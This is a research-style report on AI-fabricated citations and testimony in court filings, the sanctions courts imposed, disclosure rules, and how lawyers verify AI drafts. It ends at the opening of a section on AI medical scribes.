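*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, was the first such case to attract wide attention. The lawyers in this injury claim against an airline used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

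Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's summary, Castel penalised them largely because they stood by the citations after others challenged them.

### Two lawyers who supplied their own documents

The lawyers in *Mata* asked a chatbot for legal authority and gave it little source material. In two 2026 cases, lawyers gave the AI system documents from their own case, which might seem safer.

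#### *United States v. Farris*

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug case in Kentucky, then appealed against a ruling that increased his sentencing level because he had played a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without a disciplinary finding. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to it, and repeated the process for the reply brief.

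In *United States v. Farris* (2026), judges on the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, became suspicious of a brief when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They reported that three quotations in the brief did not appear in the sources cited. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two to the court's own earlier decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges couldn't find similar wording in any other authority, which made a mix-up between two sources unlikely.

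The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It presented *Washington* as reversing an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase. In *Anthony*, the court did overturn the increase, but on a narrow point about counting that had nothing to do with Farris. According to the brief, there was no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had supervised anyone, but he had conceded that he did.

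All three citations were to real authorities that did not support the claims they were cited for. The judges held that the authorities being real did not excuse Howe, and that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher.

In the opinion, the judges identified no error in the brief's account of the uploaded documents. CoCounsel may have summarised them accurately, or the judges may have concentrated on the legal authorities. Either way, the system misstated the law even though it had the case papers.

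Howe admitted what had happened as soon as the court asked, and the judges did not fine him. But they refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris needed a new lawyer and new briefs, so he had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

#### The New Mexico murder appeal

*New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a brief that contained invented police testimony and witnesses. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, submitted it in the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons told the New Mexico Supreme Court on 21 August 2026 that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. He had expected "a bulletproof summary". The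 court questioned several details, including a description of the gunman's clothes as dark pants and a white shirt.

Aarons could have caught every one of these inventions by checking a source he already had. Mistakes in a computer-generated transcript might explain a wrong word or a wrong speaker, but could hardly explain the invention of whole witnesses. Aarons said he used ChatGPT when he agreed to take the appeal in 2025, so a current model might not make the same error. A fluent summary of a trial is still especially risky for an appeal lawyer, who often was not at the trial and so cannot check the summary against memory.

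At the hearing, Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked Aarons whether he followed the news at all, since lawyers relying on material invented by AI were a front-page story every day. In September, the court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to the disciplinary board. The justices said he lacked remorse and concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, had made an honest mistake and had not understood how much AI could invent. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

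#### Other false accounts of case documents

Courts have found smaller errors of the same kind in other filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, about a brief that a lawyer had drafted largely with AI. Most of its errors concerned case law, but it also attributed an invented quotation to the opponent's brief and wrongly stated that the opponent had never served a formal motion for sanctions. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another 2026 appeal, the lawyers' briefs misrepresented the record and cited invented cases, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

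Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim personal statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. An AI system following that instruction could misrepresent how the woman had described her experience, even without inventing any events. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

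### How far the penalties vary

The table compares *Mata*, *Farris* and the New Mexico case with four other US decisions. The account of *Fletcher* comes from Elrod's opinion, and the account of *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) comes from the order in that case by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) and Vaquill describe *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, and the law firm Steptoe describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*.

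| Case | What the filings contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (June 2023) | At least six invented cases | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette* (December 2025 and March 2026) | 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations | About $110,000 in penalties and costs; lawsuit permanently dismissed |
| *Fletcher* (February 2026) | 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements | $2,500 |
| *Farris* (April 2026) | Three invented quotations and two misdescribed decisions | No pay, removal from the case, referral for discipline |
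| *LNU* (June 2026) | Two invented cases, several false quotations and misdescribed decisions | $2,500 for each of two lawyers; six-month suspension from that court |
| *Withers* (June 2026) | Invented citations from both sides | All four lawyers removed; two barred from the district's federal court for two years |
| New Mexico appeal (September 2026) | Invented witnesses and testimony | $5,000, contempt, referral for discipline |

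The number of errors does not explain the differences in penalties. *Fletcher* had at least as many errors as most of the other cases but led to one of the smallest penalties.

The judge in *Couvrette* called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", the ABA Journal reported. It was a family dispute over a winery, and the false citations appeared in three briefs over five months. The lead lawyer had to pay the court $15,500, which matches a charge of $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. Much of the remaining sum appears to be the other side's legal costs. The judge also found that the client shared the blame, because unrebutted evidence suggested that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. That finding supported the dismissal of her claims.

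A second lawyer in *Couvrette*, who served as local counsel, had to pay about $14,000. The judge said this lawyer had failed to participate meaningfully in the case, according to Law360's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky et al*. Lawyers can therefore have to pay for filings that carry their name even if they did not write them.

Lawyers' errors sometimes harm their clients. Farris's appeal started over, but the asylum seekers in *LNU* won their case despite the errors in their brief.

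Most outcomes are much milder than those in the table. Of the 50 January entries in Charlotin's database, 18 record a warning and only four record a payment of any kind. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000. These amounts mix fines with costs, so the typical fine alone could be lower.

Judges are especially lenient with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases in a year, six involving people representing themselves. It found no large fines for non-lawyers. In a Florida case that Charlotin lists, the court recommended no penalty for a self-represented man who had tried to correct his filing and then dropped the case.

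Professional regulators can add their own penalties later. In April 2026, a California lawyer agreed to a settlement with the State Bar that recommends a 30-day suspension and ten hours of training, according to the Daily Journal. She had filed a motion with nonexistent and inaccurate citations.

English judges have relied more on referrals to regulators. In June 2025, the High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, much of it fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and did not start contempt proceedings, but it warned that contempt or even a criminal investigation could follow in the worst cases.

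### Why candour matters most

Judges in several of these cases wrote that the lawyers had made their own punishment worse. In *LNU*, which gives the fullest account, the lawyer Mike Singh Sethi had signed a brief citing "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists. He told the court that these were typing errors and asked to replace them with two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases had different page references from the ones in the brief and did not support its points.

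At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Graduates without a law licence had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in them. The invented "Eduardo" case also appeared in another of the firm's briefs, with the same volume and page number. Either an AI system had produced it twice or somebody had copied it from one brief to the other.

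The judges concluded that the two lawyers had chosen cases with similar names to hide where the citations came from. They wrote that the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief. A lawyer who discovers such an error must now tell the court and the other side immediately and explain how it happened.

The judges said that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false statement, generally regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Using AI was not itself an offence. The order itself contains an error in its citation of the test of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. It swaps the two main results, giving Westlaw a hallucination rate of 17% and Lexis 33%.

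In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free legal websites she named and found none of the false quotations. She then said that she had used AI only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs, but the judges did not believe her. Judge Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if Hersh had accepted responsibility. The judges also thought she had probably used AI to write her explanation.

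Some lawyers correct only the visible part of the error. According to Vaquill, someone in *Couvrette* deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the judge called this a coverup. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations did not exist and removed the quotation marks, leaving the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. It did not penalize the firm, which had trained more than 200 employees.

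The evidence that candour reduces penalties comes mostly from judges' explanations. Simply comparing outcomes would not isolate the effect of candour, because lawyers who admit their errors may also have made fewer of them or have better records. But the explanations are consistent across courts, and judges have good reason to reward honesty because they have to rely on what lawyers tell them.

Other circumstances can outweigh candour or the lack of it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor knowingly submitted a brief containing invented quotations and misstated decisions. He had drafted it with AI and not checked it. The court found that he had not been candid and that his position of trust made this worse, but it limited the penalty to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences. Aarons admitted using ChatGPT but was still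 held in contempt because the justices thought he was not sorry.

### Rules on certification and disclosure

Many judges have tried to prevent errors by making lawyers state how they prepared a filing. In December 2025, the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of US court orders listed six that prohibited AI, 224 that required disclosure, verification or both, and 522 that only urged caution.

Florida has gone further than individual orders by changing its court rules. Filings there must include verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

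The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule and rejected it. The proposal would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed and issued a reminder of those rules instead. In *Fletcher*, Elrod still maintained that the existing rules were enough, though she thought the problem was getting worse.

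The case for a certificate is that it makes lawyers stop while they can still correct the filing. It also removes the excuse that they did not know the risk. A false certificate is easy to punish because the court does not have to decide how careful the lawyer should have been.

The main objection to requiring lawyers to certify their citations is that a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it may sign the certificate without reading it too. Sethi and Rounds said that their firm banned generative AI and required its writers to check every citation, but neither instruction worked. The Daily Journal reports that the California State Bar has charged another lawyer with citing a nonexistent case and falsely certifying that he had verified it. If the charge is true, the certificate did not prevent the error, but it gave the regulator a second ground for discipline.

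Disclosure also depends on lawyers knowing when they have used AI. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case "unsatisfactory". According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. A lawyer in that position might honestly certify that no AI was involved. A rule that requires lawyers to check their work, whatever tool they used, avoids this problem.

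The wording determines which errors a certificate covers. For two years, every lawyer at Sethi's firm must disclose in each filing whether anyone used AI and which tool. The signer must also certify that they reviewed the filing and that every citation and quotation refers to existing authority. Read literally, that certificate could be true even if the brief misdescribed a real decision, as Howe's did. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" might cover that error, but because it concerns legal authorities, it would not obviously cover invented witnesses.

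The Oregon Court of Appeals uses a broader definition in a notice to filers. It counts quotations that are not in the cited source, legal propositions that have no reasonable relation to the citation, and facts with no basis in the record. That definition would cover both Howe's brief and Aarons's. New Mexico judges are drafting separate guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people representing themselves, and cited the Aarons case as one reason, according to KANW (2026).

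### Do sanctions deter?

The growing number of cases does not by itself show that sanctions have failed. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, used Charlotin's data to count 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. The count rose even though *Mata* was famous throughout this period, but lawyers and the public also used AI far more, and judges learned what to look for. Cases could therefore have multiplied even if each AI-assisted filing had become less likely to contain an invention.

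The number of decisions may now be falling. Robert reports 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence about the effect of sanctions.

The decline is not yet certain, because Charlotin is still finding older decisions. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, so 944 of his 2,334 decisions date from before 2026. At the end of December 2025, the database held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He must therefore have added roughly 230 pre-2026 decisions since then, an increase of about a third. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by only 23% to match the current first-quarter figure.

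Decisions also come well after the filings they concern. In *LNU*, the court heard the case in October 2025 and issued sanctions in June 2026. A drop in decisions in late 2026 would therefore partly reflect what people filed months earlier, before some of this year's best-known penalties.

Sanctions may not deter much, partly because few cases lead to one. By Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision on penalties, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Even the higher 2025 percentages cover only errors that a court had found.

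A few cases also account for most of the money. ComplexDiscovery reports at least $145,000 in US sanctions for invented citations in the first quarter of 2026. *Couvrette*, the Oregon case, and a $30,000 Sixth Circuit penalty together make up about $140,000 of that. The tally is incomplete, since its $250 for February omits the $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher*. Still, a lawyer who read about *Couvrette* would overestimate the usual sanction.

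Sanctions can have only a limited effect on people without lawyers, who account for most of the US cases. They have no licence to lose, and many will never go to court again or read about someone else's fine. Lawyers have stronger reasons to pay attention, but cases involving them have risen too. Vaquill counted 207 such cases in the US in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

Lawyers have responded differently to court warnings. In June 2025, another judge told Hersh that further careless conduct would probably lead to a financial penalty, but she filed the brief in *Fletcher* about three months later. Sethi and Rounds made the change the court wanted by hiring a licensed lawyer to read every brief, though only after the court threatened to suspend or disbar them.

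Fewer decisions about invented cases would not necessarily mean that filings had become more faithful. Elrod wrote that the errors are now often false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, courts will catch a smaller share of the errors, and the number of decisions will fall faster than the number of errors.

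## How do lawyers check AI output, and how well does it work?

To check an AI-drafted court filing fully, a lawyer has to confirm that each authority exists, contains the words quoted from it, supports the point made and is still good law. They also have to compare each statement of fact with the record. Bar associations ask for most of this, and lawyers say in surveys that they take checking seriously, but no study has measured what share of AI errors practising lawyers catch.

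### The five steps

| Step | Errors it catches | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the authority and compare its name and reference | Invented cases; a real reference attached to the wrong case | Any false account of a real case |
| Find each quotation on the cited page | Invented or altered quotations; wrong page numbers | False paraphrases; real words taken out of context |
| Read enough of the authority to know what the court decided | Misgrounded citations and misstated decisions | An accurate account of a decision that a later court overruled |
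| Run the authority through a citator | Overruled cases and repealed statutes | An old rule attributed to a case that is still good law |
| Compare each factual statement with the record | Invented testimony, wrong dates, wrong speakers | Facts that the draft leaves out |

The name matters in the first step because a reference can be real and still belong to another case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a decision at that reference, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

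They also describe a 2025 brief in a Pennsylvania case that would have passed the first two steps. The lawyer wrote that a state appeals court had emphasised in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that plaintiffs must show exactly what the defamatory statement was and where it came from. The case exists and the sentence contained no quotation to look up, but the opinion does not discuss that requirement.

A citator can't replace reading the case. It would not have revealed the error when Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* for a rule that *Lopez* had overruled.

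Some lawyers can't complete every step with the databases they have. CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, doesn't show whether a case is still good law and often lacks the official page numbers. Searches there found no result for 132 genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' test set, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. The first step is easier for Canadian lawyers because one free database, CanLII, covers all the country's courts.

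None of the five steps reliably exposes an omission. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the research. A New York judge has called failure to follow controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings. A lawyer who knows the field might notice that a leading case is missing, but only by remembering it.

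### What the bar asks for

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its main guidance on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. It says lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, though they may draw on someone else's expertise. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

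The opinion's example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract in the large set.

Under Opinion 512, a firm's managers must also set clear policies on AI use, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers and staff are trained and follow the ethics rules. After *Farris*, in which a staff member had produced the first drafts with CoCounsel, the law firm Reed Smith gave stricter advice. Its *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* tells lawyers not to delegate verification to non-lawyers at all.

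#### How much testing is enough

The opinion gives no sample size, but a standard calculation gives one. If a tool makes errors in a share *q* of documents, the chance that *n* documents are all error-free is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends roughly that many error-free audits before deciding to skip review.

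A lawyer who can tolerate errors in 5% of contract summaries needs to check about 60 summaries and find no errors, or about 300 if the limit is 1%. Finding no errors in ten summaries rules out only error rates above about 26%.

For court filings, the number of citations a lawyer would need to check becomes impractical. Suppose a lawyer files briefs with 20 citations each and will accept one invented citation in every 100 briefs. That allows an error rate of about 0.05% per citation. To establish that the rate is that low, the lawyer would have to check about 6,000 citations and find none invented.

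General chatbots have not come close to that rate. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The best model, a GPT-4o release from 2024, invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so for 6.57%. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would have a 74% chance of containing at least one such error. Newer models and legal research tools may do much better, but a lawyer would need a very large test to know that they were good enough.

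Williams doubts that lawyers can apply the opinion's standard at all. A lawyer may test a tool on short documents and then use it on long ones, or test it on one state's law and use it for another's. The vendor may also change the model without changing its name. These are good reasons to distrust a small pilot. Williams also argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each one is unique. That seems too strong for repetitive work. A firm that summarises thousands of similar leases can check a random sample to learn something about the rest, though this wouldn't work for a single unusual appeal.

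#### Newer guidance

In 2026, the New York State Bar Association's AI committee acknowledged that independent benchmarks of legal AI are not available. According to Williams, the committee still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". New York's courts have since adopted a model rule, in effect from June 2026, that individual judges can use to require careful review of AI-assisted filings. The court system considers general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing by its own judges and staff.

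The New York City Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 to supplement AI research with human research. This takes more work than checking citations, but it is the most likely way to find a case the AI missed. Langham, writing for Maryland's bar, recommends the first four steps and tells lawyers to treat every AI draft as the work of a clerk on their first day.

### What lawyers say they do

Lawyers use AI often enough that fully checking its output would take a noticeable part of their week. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law firm attorneys reported using AI at least weekly. The share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

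Most published surveys measure lawyers' attitudes to checking rather than how often they check. In Supio's *Why won't attorneys use AI output they can't verify?* (2026), 99% of attorneys said they would not use AI content that they could not verify, and 79% wanted a human to review every output. Supio sells AI software to plaintiffs' lawyers and promotes output that users can trace to its source. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how often lawyers check, because a lawyer can insist on being able to verify a citation and then never check it.

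LexisNexis, another vendor, surveyed 543 legal professionals in 2026 and found that 94% used AI in their work, according to Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers increasingly prefer AI grounded in legal sources*. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports that the share concerned about inaccurate output has risen from 57% to 83% since early 2024. The company, which sells legal sources, interprets this as concern about the quality of the underlying sources. Lawyers could equally be worried about tools that misdescribe good sources, as several products did in the tests by Magesh and colleagues.

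A survey for the recruitment firm Paragon Legal comes closer to measuring behaviour. Of more than 250 legal professionals, 67% had needed to override or correct AI output, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026). So at least two-thirds had read some output closely enough to find a fault. The other third may have used AI rarely, received good output or missed the errors.

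ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports that 76% of the lawyers in a 2026 Bloomberg Law survey expected law graduates to be able to check citations in AI-generated material. The survey covered more than 1,800 students, teachers and lawyers.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they check AI output. Those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The paper interprets this as students starting to check after a bad experience. The reverse is also possible, since students who check more will find more fabrications.

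#### Policy and practice

Large firms have strict written policies. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, requires lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and it tracks completion. The firm trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and failing to verify breaches its policy.

These details are public because the policy failed to keep AI hallucinations out of an emergency motion. In April 2026, the firm apologised to a bankruptcy judge in a letter that described the training. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the letter. The firm's standard review process also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

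A firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* likewise had a written policy requiring independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed invented citations. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the task needed. That explanation is doubtful for invented cases, because looking them up would have exposed them.

Two failures can't show how often lawyers follow such policies. No published study has observed lawyers at work and recorded which citations they opened, so evidence about how they check citations comes mainly from lawyers whose mistakes were caught.

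### Where checking breaks down

Pfefferkorn took her 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025, and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4% were lawyers practising alone, 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

These figures show where the visible failures occur, but they don't prove that small firms check less carefully, because many American lawyers in private practice work alone or in small firms. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised four times in 30 days.

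Lawyers' own explanations give a better idea of what went wrong. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, collects them mostly from court records. Lawyers facing punishment have reasons to shift the blame, so their explanations may not be complete or true. But many also admit that they did not check, which they had little reason to make up.

#### Delegation

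Lawyers in the collection most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer with no experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal to draft a brief, then read, finalised and filed it without looking at the cases it cited. In New York, a lawyer reviewed a clerk's draft but not its citations. An Arizona lawyer relied on a brief writer's credentials and earlier work.

In each of these cases, somebody senior read the draft. Reading a draft for sense doesn't expose an invented case, because the case usually fits the argument. The signer may also assume that the drafter read the cited authorities, which is reasonable if the drafter is careful and worked without AI.

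After such a failure, a Texas lawyer began requiring staff who help with a draft to hand over a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage highlighted. This is a good rule because a missing printout reveals a skipped check that wouldn't be visible in the draft. JD Supra's *Adopt a Consistent Cite-Checking Approach* suggests an easier method: keeping each citation in bold or in colour until someone has updated it on Westlaw or Lexis.

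#### Deadlines

Lawyers check AI output at the end of the process, so they have less time for it whenever an earlier stage runs late. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief gave it to a paralegal and did not have time to review the draft carefully. Lawyers in Michigan were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed. They said they normally verified AI output strictly but had missed false text that AI had inserted in the descriptions of several cases. Sullivan & Cromwell's errors were in an emergency motion.

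#### Trust in a legal brand

A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her authorities in Westlaw Precision without realising that it included AI-assisted research. A lawyer in Washington, DC, switched to Lexis and its AI product Protégé after using Westlaw for twenty years. The lawyer had no problems with Protégé at first and ignored the warning to check its citations. Westlaw's AI tools appeared in six of Pfefferkorn's cases and LexisNexis's in three.

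Lawyers have long treated finding a case on Westlaw or Lexis as proof that it exists. This check still works if they open the case itself in the database, but not if they have only read about it in an AI answer on the same website.

#### Edits after the citation check

A lawyer can check every citation properly and still file a false one if software changes the text afterwards. Four attorneys told a federal judge in New York that they had initially verified their citations but had not rechecked them after using AI, according to Mealey's *Lawyers Blame Lack Of Review For AI Citation Errors* (2025). Two quotations were wrong. The Washington lawyer ran the brief through the editing program ProWritingAid after inserting the quotations, and later claimed not to have known that the brief contained new ones.

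Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have* describes an Oklahoma lawyer who asked ChatGPT only to make his writing more persuasive and did not expect it to add citations. A California lawyer had ChatGPT "enhance" his briefs and used other AI systems to look for errors, but never read the enhanced versions himself.

A language model that edits a paragraph for style can also reword the quotations in it. The safest remedy is to check citations last. If that is impossible, an ordinary document comparison of the checked and final versions will show every changed word.

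### How many errors checking catches

Williams reviewed the research on legal AI in July 2026 and found studies of how often tools fail, but none that measured how likely a reviewer is to notice. No one has measured what share of errors practising lawyers catch when they use any of the five steps on AI drafts. The trial by Schwarcz and colleagues counted the hallucinations left in students' finished work, but not the ones the students had removed.

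The closest evidence comes from an experiment on court files, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with the Los Angeles court that decides debt claims when the defendant never responds. Staff there must confirm that each file meets a list of legal requirements, such as proof of the last payment date. The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that recommends an answer for each requirement and highlights the supporting quotation in the original document.

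In one study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and judged 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the AI assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but for several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. On whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, students with the assistant were right 91% of the time, slightly less often than the assistant alone (93%).

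The students worked in good conditions for catching errors. They had a checklist, a yes-or-no question for each item, and a link to the evidence. A lawyer reviewing a 30-page brief also has to decide what to check. The students had more time than the court's own attorneys, who average about four minutes per case. But they were new to the work, and experienced staff might notice more.

How well checking works also depends on what the tool shows the reviewer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge whether an AI system had extracted data correctly. Participants saw the full source text, selected passages or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let people judge quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. The task was not legal, but the result is a reason for lawyers to check an answer against the court opinion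 itself rather than the tool's account of it.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. The more they use it, the more output they must verify by hand, because they still have a duty not to mislead the court. He calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In a reply published by Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI only for parts of a file.

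An example with assumed times shows what the disagreement depends on. A brief has 20 citations and 30 statements about the record. For each citation in an AI draft, the lawyer spends 13 minutes: 1 confirming that the case exists, 2 finding the quotation, 8 reading the decision and 2 checking the citator. A lawyer who did the research has already read the cases, so the final check takes 5 minutes per citation. Checking each statement about the record takes 2 minutes either way.

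| Work | Without AI | With an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading authorities | 6 h | – |
| Writing, or prompting and editing | 5 h | 2 h |
| Checking 20 citations | 1 h 40 min | 4 h 20 min |
| Checking 30 factual statements | 1 h | 1 h |
| Total | 13 h 40 min | 7 h 20 min |

The AI draft saves 6 hours 20 minutes, or 46%, even with full checking. A lawyer who only confirmed that the cases existed would save 11 hours 20 minutes, which helps explain the temptation to skip the other checks.

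The saving shrinks if the draft is poor. If four of the citations are bad and each takes 30 minutes to replace, the saving falls to 4 hours 20 minutes. If the lawyer then spends three hours on an independent search for missing authorities, it falls to 1 hour 20 minutes, or about 10%. So Yuvaraj's hypothesis looks most plausible where the lawyer doesn't know the field and has to rule out omissions. The saving could be substantial where the lawyer knows the field or an omission would do little harm.

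The main reply to Yuvaraj is that checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one. A researcher may open ten cases to find one worth citing, but someone checking the citation only has to open that case. The experiment by Worledge and colleagues supports this. The assistant cut review time by 30% to 34% on four requirements that meant searching many pages for a specific fact. It cut review time by 7%, too little to distinguish from chance, on a requirement that reviewers could settle by looking in one place.

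Checking may also take longer with newer models. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and chose lesser-known cases. Half of the cases cited by GPT-3.5 models had more than 500 later citations, compared with a median of 105 for one GPT-4o model. Lesser-known cases may suit the argument better, but the lawyer is less likely to know them already. In the worked example, ten extra citations would add 2 hours 10 minutes of checking, which is more than the time still saved after the independent search.

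Law Journal Newsletters (2026) takes the middle position that checking requires little effort on low-stakes tasks and a lot on core legal work. This fits the example better than either extreme. It would also fit the modest efficiency gains in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), a survey of more than 700 lawyers, although firms still learning to use the tools would report modest gains too.

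## How accurate are AI-drafted notes of medical visits?

Studies of AI scribes have found at least one error in about 30% to 70% of draft notes, going by each study's main count. Errors that could cause serious harm are much rarer. Doctors at one US health system found them in about 5% of drafts. Most of the studies tested products from 2024 or early 2025. The studies also looked for errors in such different ways that a higher rate in one does not mean its products were worse.

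### Why omissions are hard to define

The language model in an AI scribe condenses the transcript of a consultation into a draft with set sections, such as history, examination, assessment and plan. Anything the doctor notices but doesn't say aloud is missing from the transcript, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription only has to be faithful to the words spoken. Writing the note takes judgement about what the record can safely leave out.

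A note has to leave out most of the conversation, so anyone counting omissions must first decide what a complete note would contain. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of simulated visits to five AI scribes. The visits averaged 13.4 minutes, or about 2,000 words of speech at 150 words a minute, and the notes averaged 444 words.

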